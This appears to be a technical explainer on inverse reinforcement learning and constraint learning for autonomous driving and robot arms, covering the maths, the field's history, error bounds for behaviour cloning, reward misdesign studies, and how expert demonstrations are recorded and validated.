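# Inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations in driving and robotics

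## What can be inferred from watching a skilled operator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a skilled operator was trying to achieve from demonstrations, which are recordings of the operator doing a task such as driving a car or guiding a robot arm. These methods produce a reward function, a numerical score that the operator's behaviour would tend to maximise. A related method, inverse constraint learning (ICL), infers the limits the operator kept to. Engineers can then give both to a planner, the software that chooses how a machine moves, and use it to pursue the same goals in situations nobody recorded.

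Inverse reinforcement learning methods exist because good driving is easier to show than to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a motorway driver trades off, such as following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the right weights. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example in which a designer scores a merge at +1 for each action that brings two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for each action that increases the difference. A car trained on that score will match speeds, but it has no penalty for pulling in a metre ahead of another car.

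### One car following another

One example of a skilled operator is a trained driver following another car along a motorway while instruments record both vehicles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up this task for IRL in *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors*, using highD, a collection of drone recordings of 110,500 vehicles on German motorways. Their drivers were ordinary motorists, but the same description of the task applies to trained drivers.

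The *state* is the situation at one instant. Here it consists of the distance $d$ to the leading car, the follower's own speed $v$, the leader's speed $v_L$, and the relative speed $v_L - v$ (which the two speeds already fix). The *action* is the acceleration $a$, negative for braking. The *dynamics* say how the state changes. Over a time step $\Delta t$, with primes marking the next values,

$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad d' = d + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_L + v_L')\,\Delta t - \tfrac{1}{2}(v + v')\,\Delta t .$$

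Suppose the follower is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the leader is 50 m ahead, measured front to front, at a steady 23 m/s. The follower's driver brakes at 1 m/s² for one second. The follower slows to 24 m/s and covers 24.5 m while the leader covers 23 m, so the distance shrinks to 48.5 m. The follower's motion is certain once the action is known, but the leader may brake, so the dynamics are in general a probability distribution $P(s' \mid s, a)$ over next states.

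A *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory. The demonstrations in *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) include the car's past states, a map of occupied space built from laser and radar returns, the reference route, and the human driver's control actions. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, "brake gently whenever the car in front is less than two seconds ahead" is part of a policy. A neural network can also be a policy.

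*Features* are measured properties on which the score may depend. One is time headway, the distance divided by the follower's speed. Another is the constant deceleration the follower would need to avoid hitting the leader, $(v - v_L)^2 / 2(d - L)$, where $L$ is the leader's length. In the example, one second of mild braking raises the headway only from 2.0 to 2.02 seconds but, with a 5 m car ahead, cuts the needed deceleration by about three quarters, from 0.044 to 0.011 m/s². The braking achieves almost nothing for a driver who cares about headway, so the choice of features affects what an algorithm can conclude about the driver.

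The usual *reward* is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$. The weights act as exchange rates, for instance between a little more headway and a little less speed. Put together, the set of states $S$, the set of actions $A$, the dynamics $P$, the reward $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the cars got there. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward,

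$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how strongly the driver values future rewards. At ten steps per second, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a reward ten seconds away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

### Limits as well as preferences

Some of what a careful driver does looks less like a trade than a refusal. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more costs $c_i(s,a)$, none of them negative, each with a threshold $\varepsilon_i$. The policy must now maximise the same expected reward subject to

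$$C_i(\pi) \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i ,$$

where $C_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of the cost $c_i$ under the policy $\pi$, discounted in the same way as the reward.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a *hard constraint* as one whose threshold equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, normally zero. A *soft constraint* has a higher threshold, and only the average cost has to stay within it. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that each second spent less than a second behind the car ahead has a cost of one. A threshold of zero forbids driving that close. With a threshold of two, a driver who keeps well back on nineteen trips and tailgates for forty seconds on the twentieth still meets the constraint, because the average cost is exactly two per trip.

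A limit can also depend on the state. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that a short distance between merging cars may be acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, while fast, sparse traffic in bad weather calls for a longer one. A single value for the minimum gap would not cover both cases.

A penalty large enough to explain an operator's choices in one environment may be too small to act as a hard constraint in another. In an example from the survey, with one number filled in here, the shortest route to a goal earns 10 but passes through a certain state, while the next shortest avoids that state and earns 9. The operator always takes the longer route. An algorithm can explain this by forbidding the state, or by a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the short route's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where the longer route earns only 8, the constraint still rules out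 the short route. With the penalty, the machine takes the short route, because 8.5 is more than 8, and enters the state the operator always avoided. Similarly, a car following another might close up on it because it is running late.

### The inverse problem and what it assumes

Ordinary planning finds a policy given a reward and constraints. The inverse problem is to use demonstrations and a model of the dynamics to find a reward, a set of constraints, or both, under which the demonstrated trajectories are optimal or nearly optimal.

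Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) proper infers the reward, while inverse constraint learning (ICL) usually takes the reward as known and infers limits from the high-reward trajectories that the operator passed up. Inferring both at once is harder because a reward and a limit can explain the same behavior. A driver who stays two seconds behind the car ahead may strongly dislike short headways, or may be keeping a margin from a one-second limit. Even without limits, many rewards fit the same data, including one that is zero everywhere. No one drives perfectly, so most methods assume only that better trajectories are more likely (the maximum entropy model).

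These inferences depend on the operator being competent. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the demonstrator is trying to maximise some reward, perhaps without succeeding, but their method includes no independent check on whether that reward is a good one. In one of their simulator experiments, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm learned a positive weight on collisions, and the resulting policy spent 13.3% of its time in collision, compared with 11.7% for the demonstrator. Less obvious bad habits in a training set can have the same effect.

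The operator and the machine must also have the same information. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared drivers who had another car within a second of their rear bumper with drivers whose follower was at least three seconds back. Across 81 pairs of episodes in which the leading car had a similar speed profile, the tailgated drivers kept an average headway of 2.48 seconds and the others 3.67. Denser traffic may explain some of the difference, and a few very long gaps raise the second average. Still, a forward-facing recorder would log the same state in both cases, followed by different actions. An algorithm working from those logs would have to treat the difference as noise or blend two preferences into one that no driver had. Economists who infer preferences from choices have long dealt with a version of this problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement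 Learning* that these economists assume the analyst sees only part of what the decision maker sees, so a deliberate choice can look random.

Finally, the machine should respond to its controls roughly as the operator's vehicle did. From 25 m/s, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² stops in about 35 m, while a loaded van that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 63 m. Arora and Doshi report the standard argument that a reward survives a change of dynamics better than a policy does, because it describes what the operator is trying to achieve rather than how. That holds only if the reward's features separate the two. A preferred headway learned from the car depends on the car's braking, so the van would keep a headway suited to the car.

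### Where the idea came from

The question is older than machine learning. A control engineer normally picks a performance index, a formula for how bad each error is, and computes the control law that minimises it. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) instead started with a control law and sought every index for which it is optimal. His complete answer covered linear systems with constant coefficients, a linear control law, fully measurable states, quadratic losses and a single control variable.

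Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, applied inverse optimal control to people, using published models of operators who worked a control to cancel an error on a display. In their simplest case the error $x$ obeys $\dot{x} = -ax + u$, the operator applies $u = -Kx$, and the index to be minimised is the integral of $qx^2 + u^2$. Working backwards gives $q = K(K + 2a)$. An operator with $K = 2$ and $a = 1$ therefore behaves as though squared error mattered eight times as much as squared effort. To get this result they had to ignore reaction delay and fix the weight on effort at 1. On harder tasks some of the weights came out negative, as if the operator wanted the error to grow. One explanation they offered was that the operators had been responding to quantities missing from the models, and adding one such quantity to one model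 did give a sensible answer. Driving data has the same problem when a forward-facing recorder misses a tailgating car that the driver is responding to.

Russell posed inverse reinforcement learning as a problem for learning agents in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), partly to help model human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell then stated it for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms, two of which needed the operator's entire policy. Abbeel and Ng worked from recorded trajectories and did not try to recover the true reward. Their algorithm looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, even though that reward is unknown. This aim is easier to reach, and it was enough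 for their simulated car to learn five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration each.

### Why machines that can injure people are a harder case

According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. A poor route only delays a traveller by some minutes, so an error rate that would pass unnoticed in route advice may be far too high for a car, which can kill somebody by following too closely.

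In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the demonstrator of the careful driving style had no collisions in two minutes, and the learned policy's collision figure was 0.0001. That is excellent imitation, but it still falls short. If the figure is read as a share of time steps, at ten steps a second, the policy spends roughly one step in collision every seventeen minutes. This is no criticism of the experiment, which was about driving styles and not safety. But two minutes is also too short to establish that the demonstrator was safe, since a driver who crashes every five minutes on average would often go that long without a crash.

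Reinforcement learning, the usual way to turn a reward into a policy, improves by trial and error, and errors on a real road cause the accidents that the work is meant to prevent. Engineers can run the trials in a simulator instead, but the results then depend on how well it reproduces the road and the other drivers.

More demonstrations help less than one might hope, because the better the demonstrator, the fewer near-accidents the recordings contain, and those are the situations where the machine most needs examples. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that robots outside the factory inevitably meet combinations of tasks and constraints that no one can list in advance. For a car following another, one of the more common surprises is a cut-in, when a driver from the next lane moves into the gap ahead and forces the follower to brake. Song (2026),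 in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used IRL to predict cut-ins in the highD recordings. The best models were right more than 75% of the time overall, but for cut-ins, precision (the share of predicted cut-ins that happened) reached at most 51%, and recall (the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted) at most 49%.

That is far better than the 4.4% precision of the physics-based model Song used for comparison. A car relying on the predictions would still miss about half the cut-ins, and about half of its warnings would be false. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because most drivers stay in their lane. If one encounter in twenty ended in a cut-in, a program that never predicted one would be 95% accurate.

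Because of these difficulties, engineers first decide whether to learn the behaviour they want from demonstrations, or whether copying the actions or writing rules would work better. They then record suitable operators, fit a reward, and identify what the recordings leave undetermined. Next they infer the hard limits and decide how the machine will enforce them. They build the planner only after these steps, with independent safety checks around it, and then test the complete machine to produce the evidence that standards bodies and regulators expect.

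## When to infer a reward, copy the actions or write the rules by hand

Inferring a reward is one way to build a controller. Engineers can also write the driving rules by hand, write a reward and let an algorithm optimise it in simulation, or train a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions, which is called behaviour cloning. Some recent systems combine behaviour cloning with a hand-written reward.

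| Approach | What it needs | What it yields | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Engineers who can foresee the situations | A planner that people can read and check | A situation arises that no rule covers |
| Hand-written reward with reinforcement learning | A reward and a simulator | A policy | The policy exploits mistakes in the reward or the simulator |
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded states and actions | A policy | Small errors lead to unfamiliar states and then larger errors |
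| IRL | Demonstrations, features, and a simulator or dynamics model | A reward, and a policy computed from it | The features omit something the operator cared about, or several rewards fit |
| Cloning plus a hand-written reward | Demonstrations, a reward and a simulator | A policy | The balance between the two is wrong |

Hand-written rules are the easiest of the three to verify, but they cannot cover every situation a car might meet, as Hu, Chang and Wang point out in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025). They found that engineers mostly use learned planners for higher-level decisions, such as which manoeuvre to make, and keep conventional methods as a safety layer.

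### The trouble with rewards written by hand

An engineer has less to specify in a reward than in a full set of rules, because an algorithm works out the actions. The engineer still has to weight the reward's terms correctly, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that published weights were often wrong. They reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. For nine of the rewards, they could estimate the total score of a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway and of a trip in which the car never leaves its parking space. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards.

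One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points for crossing completely into another lane and 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash at the halfway point, at 60 km/h, the total is

$$500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501 .$$

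Staying parked scores 0 and completing the trip scores 1,003.

The two rewards that passed this test did badly on a second one, which asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours not driving at all. One of them, for crossing intersections, gives about 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash. Driving and staying put score the same when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

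$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p \approx 0.835$, or five successful crossings for every crash. The other reward was stricter and tolerated a collision about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimated that a policy at that limit would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

The CARLA reward gives 1,000 points per kilometre of progress, so its collision penalty would have to be about 100 million points to rule out any policy that crashes more than once in 100,000 km. A learning algorithm given such a penalty early in training, while it still crashes constantly, may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a competent policy, or raising the penalty to its full value as training proceeds.

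These were research prototypes, and one of the seven came from a racing game, but the way researchers designed them is a concern for real cars too. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and situations it was tuned on. At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded driving habits instead of outcomes. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

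IRL replaces the guessed weights with fitted ones, though someone usually still has to choose the features. But as Knox and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can compare a learned reward with the true one, because the true one is unknown. The crash-or-park comparison works just as well on a learned reward, and an engineer should run it before using one. Some of the other checks are less practical. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate a driving reward, and judged driving too complex for anyone to check by hand whether a reward encourages unintended behaviour.

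### Copying the actions, and how errors compound

Behaviour cloning avoids the reward altogether. Given $N$ recorded pairs of states and actions, it chooses the parameters $\theta$ of a policy to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i\big),$$

where, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, explain, $\ell$ is typically the squared error for continuous actions such as acceleration. This is ordinary supervised learning. It needs no simulator and no model of how the car moves.

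The weakness is that the recorded states are the ones the expert reached. Suppose a cloned driver brakes slightly late. The gap to the car ahead is now shorter than in any recording, so the policy has to extrapolate, and its next action is likely to be worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let a trip last $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a trip, then

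$$J(\pi_{\text{clone}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + T^2\epsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities to make a mistake, and the other counts the later steps that a mistake can spoil.

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. It never recovers from an error, so every step from then on has a cost of 1. The expected cost is about 0.5 over ten seconds and about 48 over a hundred seconds, nearly a hundred times as much for a trip ten times as long. The bound is 1 for the shorter trip and 100 for the longer one. For a trip of a thousand seconds, the bound is 10,000, which is the highest cost possible, so it no longer guarantees anything.

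Recovery is often easier than this in driving, since a car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can steer back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that if one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost of the rest of the trip, assuming the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate, that is 0.5 for the hundred-second trip. However, $\epsilon$ now has to be low in the states the *clone* visits. Their algorithm, DAgger, therefore lets the clone drive, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, and retrains on the enlarged data set. On a real road, this means letting a policy that still makes mistakes control the car. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that asking the expert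 cannot improve on cloning in the worst case, so it may not help where mistakes are irreversible.

The quadratic bound is only a worst case. The cloned policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) drove for hours without a collision on both training and held-out routes. It made 72,000 decisions an hour, each in a situation that its earlier decisions had produced. However, there was no other traffic, and the result is the author's observation, not a measured failure rate.

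*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that errors in copying an expert's actions can compound badly even when the expert's behaviour and the machine's dynamics are smooth and deterministic. Demonstrations with good enough coverage prevent this. Knowing the dynamics also prevents it if the expert's own control is stable, because the engineer can then rule out any policy that would make the machine unstable.

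### What IRL does differently

An IRL algorithm typically proposes a reward, finds a policy that does well on it, runs that policy in a simulator, and compares the resulting trajectories with the expert's. If the simulated car drifts off the road, the drift shows up in the comparison and the next reward penalises it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) proved in *Of Moments and Matching* that methods of this type lose at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon T$, whereas the bound for methods that use only the recordings is proportional to $\epsilon T^2$.

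The two $\epsilon$s measure different things. Consider a policy that has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake on the first of 100 steps and is otherwise perfect. Its expected loss is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. Cloning measures the policy's error in the expert's states, which is 1% on one step and zero on the other 99. The average is 0.0001, so the fit looks almost perfect. IRL measures the error in the policy's own simulated trajectories, where the car spends 1% of all steps in the wrong place. That error is a hundred times larger for the same policy, and the IRL algorithm can keep working to reduce it.

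This advantage depends on a simulator or a dynamics model, because without one the policy can't generate trajectories to compare with the expert's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a tutorial, calls access to such a model essential for controlling the error. The model also has to be accurate in situations where the policy goes wrong, such as emergency braking, which demonstrations by good drivers seldom include.

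The proof also assumes that the rewards under consideration include the expert's real one, and that the search for a policy succeeds. In the worst case, the number of trials this search needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, according to *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which proposes keeping the search close to the states the expert visited. Sometimes no available policy can reproduce the expert, perhaps because the human saw something the sensors missed. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) showed that IRL can still avoid quadratic error in this case if, at every stage of training, some available policy improves on the current one nearly as much as choosing the best action in each state would.

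### Waymo's test of cloning with a safety reward

In 2022 researchers at Waymo, Google and Berkeley tried to get the benefits of both copying and a reward, on a much larger scale than earlier work. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

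where the second term is behaviour cloning and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The hand-written reward $R$ has only two parts. One is zero while the nearest vehicle is at least a metre away and falls to −1 at contact. The other is zero until the car comes within a metre of the road edge, and falls to −2 by a metre beyond it.

They compared it with pure cloning, with reinforcement learning on the same reward (SAC), and with MGAIL, a close relative of IRL that trains a policy in simulation until a second network cannot tell its driving from the expert's. A classifier had ranked the segments by how likely a collision or near miss was. All four methods did best overall on the hardest tenth of the training data, with these results:

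| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, full test set | Distance covered relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the best of the other methods. On the full test set, MGAIL failed slightly less often and made more progress, although the gap in failures was about as large as the variation between training runs. BC-SAC's lower progress probably comes from its reward. A parked car gets the maximum reward of zero, so only the cloning term favors moving. In a smaller experiment, adding a modest reward for progress corrected much of this shortfall without making the car noticeably less safe.

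The simulator was also a limitation because other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react. A car that slowed more than the original driver might therefore be struck from behind. Of 40 BC-SAC failures that Lu and colleagues classified, 15 were collisions of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. Some of these collisions might not happen in real traffic, but real drivers' reactions might cause others.

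### Learning with little or no human data

More recent work relies less on demonstrations. In self-play, every car in a simulated scene runs a copy of the same policy, which improves by trial and error. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that pure self-play can produce effective conventions that are incompatible with how people drive. They gave the policy a minimal reward for reaching its goal safely, plus a term that keeps its behavior close to that in a 30-minute sample of human driving. Comparable imitation methods use about 1,250 hours of driving, roughly 2,500 times as much. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the policies coordinated with recorded human drivers they had not trained on.

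Self-play may matter less than the simulation it runs in. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that shared the road with up to ten copies of itself with one trained as the only learner in mixed simulated traffic. Average performance was similar, even though the self-play runs had twice as many training updates.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) challenges IRL more directly, because a learned reward should be most useful when the location changes. The study adapted driving policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh with a single reward function and no demonstrations from either American city. The adapted policies did substantially better than the originals on a combination of success and realism.

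### Choosing between them

New layouts are still a good reason to infer a reward if the preference it captures carries over to them. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), the learned reward must capture a stable preference rather than local congestion or a sensor quirk. An engineer can test this by fitting the reward in one place and checking its predictions against a few demonstrations from another. If a simple reward for safety and progress works in both places, IRL adds little.

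A stronger reason to infer a reward is that engineers may need to inspect or edit the objective, and neither cloning nor self-play with a little human data produces a description of what the human drivers wanted. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an engineer can read off how much speed a driver gives up for an extra metre of headway, apply the crash-or-park test, raise a weight that looks too low and plan again without collecting more data. Most of this is not possible when the reward is a large neural network.

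Inferring a reward is a waste of effort when engineers already know the objective. If a robot arm has to move a part to a fixed position as quickly as its motors allow, they should write that down and optimise it. The same goes for the known parts of a larger objective. Engineers don't need demonstrations to know that a car should stay on the road, and Lu and colleagues wrote that part of the objective by hand.

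IRL is also the wrong choice without an adequate simulator or dynamics model. To check a model, the engineer can first feed it the recorded actions and see whether it reproduces the recorded motion, including the hardest braking and steering in the data. A model that fails this test will also mispredict the consequences of the algorithm's own mistakes. Cloning is then the better option for a short task with dense demonstrations. For an arm that makes ten decisions a second for five seconds, with one error in 10,000 decisions, the Ross and Bagnell bound on the clone's added error is 0.25 out of a possible 50. On longer tasks, the engineer can ask the expert to correct the clone as it runs under supervision, or use conventional control instead.

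## Collecting demonstrations: who, how, how many and how clean

Before inferring a reward, engineers must choose whose behaviour to record. An IRL algorithm treats that behaviour as good or nearly good, so the choice sets the standard for the machine.

### Who counts as an expert

Some companies record people they pay to drive well. The test data for *TreeIRL* (2025), a driving planner, came from expert drivers operating a self-driving car by hand in Las Vegas. The German company Yaak used driving schools instead. Its *LeRobot goes to driving school* describes Learning to Drive (L2D), a data set from 60 identically equipped electric cars in 30 German cities. The experts are instructors with at least 10,000 hours of teaching. Learners with 10 to 50 hours of experience did the same driving tasks in the same cars. Yaak considers the instructors' driving optimal and free of mistakes. That judgment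 is a good reason to record instructors, but it is not a measurement, and even careful instructors can sometimes follow too closely.

Ordinary traffic is cheaper to record and more varied. But the highD motorway recordings include whoever happened to drive past, and nobody knows how experienced those drivers were or whether they were in a hurry.

For robot arms, the expert is often a teleoperator, who controls the robot remotely. Surgeons who use surgical robots are also teleoperators, and they are convenient to record because the robot already turns their hand movements into commands. However, the instrument log omits what the surgeon knew about the patient's anatomy. A teleoperator who is an expert at the task may also be inexperienced with the controls.

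Demonstrations are harder to learn from when the expert acts on information the learner doesn't have. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied the programs that researchers use as expert drivers in the CARLA simulator. These programs read the simulator's internal state, so they may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and a learner that has only cameras sees a car braking for no reason. The programs also know every other car's exact speed, so they can safely perform manoeuvres that would be dangerous for a car with noisy sensors. *LEAD* reports that this mismatch significantly reduces the learner's performance, and addressed it by restricting the information the expert could use. Human drivers can also know things the sensors don't record, such as when the local school lets out.

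### What each recording method distorts

An instrumented car records its driver's pedals and steering directly, but it has to estimate what other road users are doing. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) found scenes in the Waymo Open Motion data set where detected vehicles overlapped. A program that measures gaps would count these overlaps as extreme tailgating. Drivers who know about the cameras may also drive more carefully than usual.

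Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) point out in *CROWD* that people disproportionately post dashcam videos of collisions, near misses and confrontations. Their own collection, drawn from 82,484 YouTube uploads, deliberately leaves out crashes. Commonly shared videos therefore make driving look more dangerous than it is, while this collection makes it look safer, so neither can show how often drivers get into dangerous situations.

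A drone sees every car from above, including any tailgater. It cannot see the pedals, so the engineer has to compute acceleration from three successive positions:

$$a_t \approx \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the acceleration has an error of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$. With $\sigma$ = 2 cm and ten frames a second, that is 4.9 m/s², about as large as hard braking. Smoothing the positions removes most of this error, but it also makes real emergency braking look weaker than it was.

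Teleoperation has the advantage that the operator sees only what the robot's sensors transmit, but it introduces delay. If the picture arrives 0.2 seconds late, the operator of a vehicle moving at 10 m/s is reacting to the view from 2 m back, so the log should pair each action with the picture the operator was looking at. Operators who cannot feel contact may also move slowly, and an algorithm could wrongly infer that they prefer low speed.

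Guiding a robot arm by hand lets the demonstrator feel contact, but the person supplies some of the force, so the log contains positions without the motor commands that would produce them. The speed depends on how fast the person can comfortably push the arm, and their body may block the camera. One fix is to have the robot repeat the path under its own power and record that run as well.

### What to log

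States and actions must be aligned in time. Yaak recorded six cameras, satellite position, a motion sensor, and the car's own readings of speed, pedals, steering angle, indicators and gear. It aligned them all to one camera, accepting images up to 20 milliseconds apart, in which time a car at 25 m/s travels half a metre. It then reduced everything to ten samples a second.

Small clock errors can build up. About 30% of the videos in *CROWD* run at 29.97 frames a second, but Alam and colleagues processed them as if they ran at 30. Over an average segment of about 20 minutes, the error reaches 1.2 seconds. That hardly matters for counting pedestrians, but if an engineer matched a pedal log to such a video by frame number, a car at 25 m/s would end up 30 m from where the log placed it. Events in the video would be timestamped too early, so the driver would seem to take over a second longer to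 brake for a hazard than they really did.

The log should also record what the operator could perceive and intended to do, including the view behind, the other road users, and the route. L2D provides ten points along the next 100 m of road and an instruction like those from a navigation device. Without a route, an algorithm may wrongly infer that a driver heading for an exit prefers the slow lane.

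The machine's configuration matters too, including its load, tyres and any driver assistance in use. If adaptive cruise control was keeping the distance, the recorded headway reflects the system's setting rather than the driver's judgement at that moment.

### How many clean runs make an absence informative

A hard limit appears in demonstrations only as something the operator never does. If no recorded driver passed within a metre of a cyclist, the drivers may have been avoiding it, or they may just never have had occasion to. Suppose an operator who did not have the limit would enter the region with probability $p$ on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $N$ of them stay out is $(1-p)^N$. The clean runs rule out such an operator at the 5% level when

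$$(1-p)^N < 0.05, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} \text{ for small } p .$$

For $p = 0.26$, ten runs are enough, since $0.74^{10} = 0.049$. For $p = 0.01$ it takes 299.

The recordings don't give the value of $p$, but an engineer can estimate it by fitting a reward without the limit, simulating an operator who follows that reward, and counting how often the simulated operator enters the region. If the estimate is 0.01 but the true value is 0.005, the number of runs needed doubles to 598. Testing many regions also takes more runs, because with 100 regions tested at the 5% level, about five could look forbidden by chance. Dividing the 5% by 100 prevents most of these errors, but for $p = 0.01$ it requires 757 clean runs.

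Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that, without any limit, one driver in ten would enter the region on 10% of runs and the other nine never would. The average $p$ is still 0.01. With one run from each of 300 drivers, the chance of a completely clean record is 4.9%, as before. With all 300 runs from one driver, it is about 90%, because that driver is probably one of the nine. Thirty drivers with ten runs each give

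$$\left(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10}\right)^{30} \approx 0.13,$$

which is still not enough. It would take 45 such drivers, or 450 runs.

Cutting recordings into shorter pieces doesn't produce more independent demonstrations. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) trained a video model on one-minute recordings divided into 2.5-second clips, which gave about 6.3 million training clips, but the 24 clips from each recording share a driver, a car and the weather. A run should also include a real opportunity to break the limit, since a drive with no cyclists provides no evidence about passing them.

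### How often good drivers break the rules

The calculation above assumes that the operator never crosses the limit, but real drivers often do. Bogdoll and colleagues measured how well traffic in Waymo recordings from six American cities kept to a three-second following distance. More than half of the drivers always kept to it, but about one in five averaged less than three-quarters of the recommended gap. They also compared speeds with the speed limit, leaving out vehicles travelling below 80% of it to exclude parked cars and traffic jams. More than 60% of the rest stayed within the limit, and very few went more than a third over it.

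The three-second gap is advice rather than law, and the measured rate of violations depends heavily on how they are defined. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) calculated a safe distance that allows for one second of reaction time. Drivers in the German recordings were closer than this about 8% of the time. In both the German and Chinese data, about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. An earlier analysis that left out the reaction time found far fewer violations.

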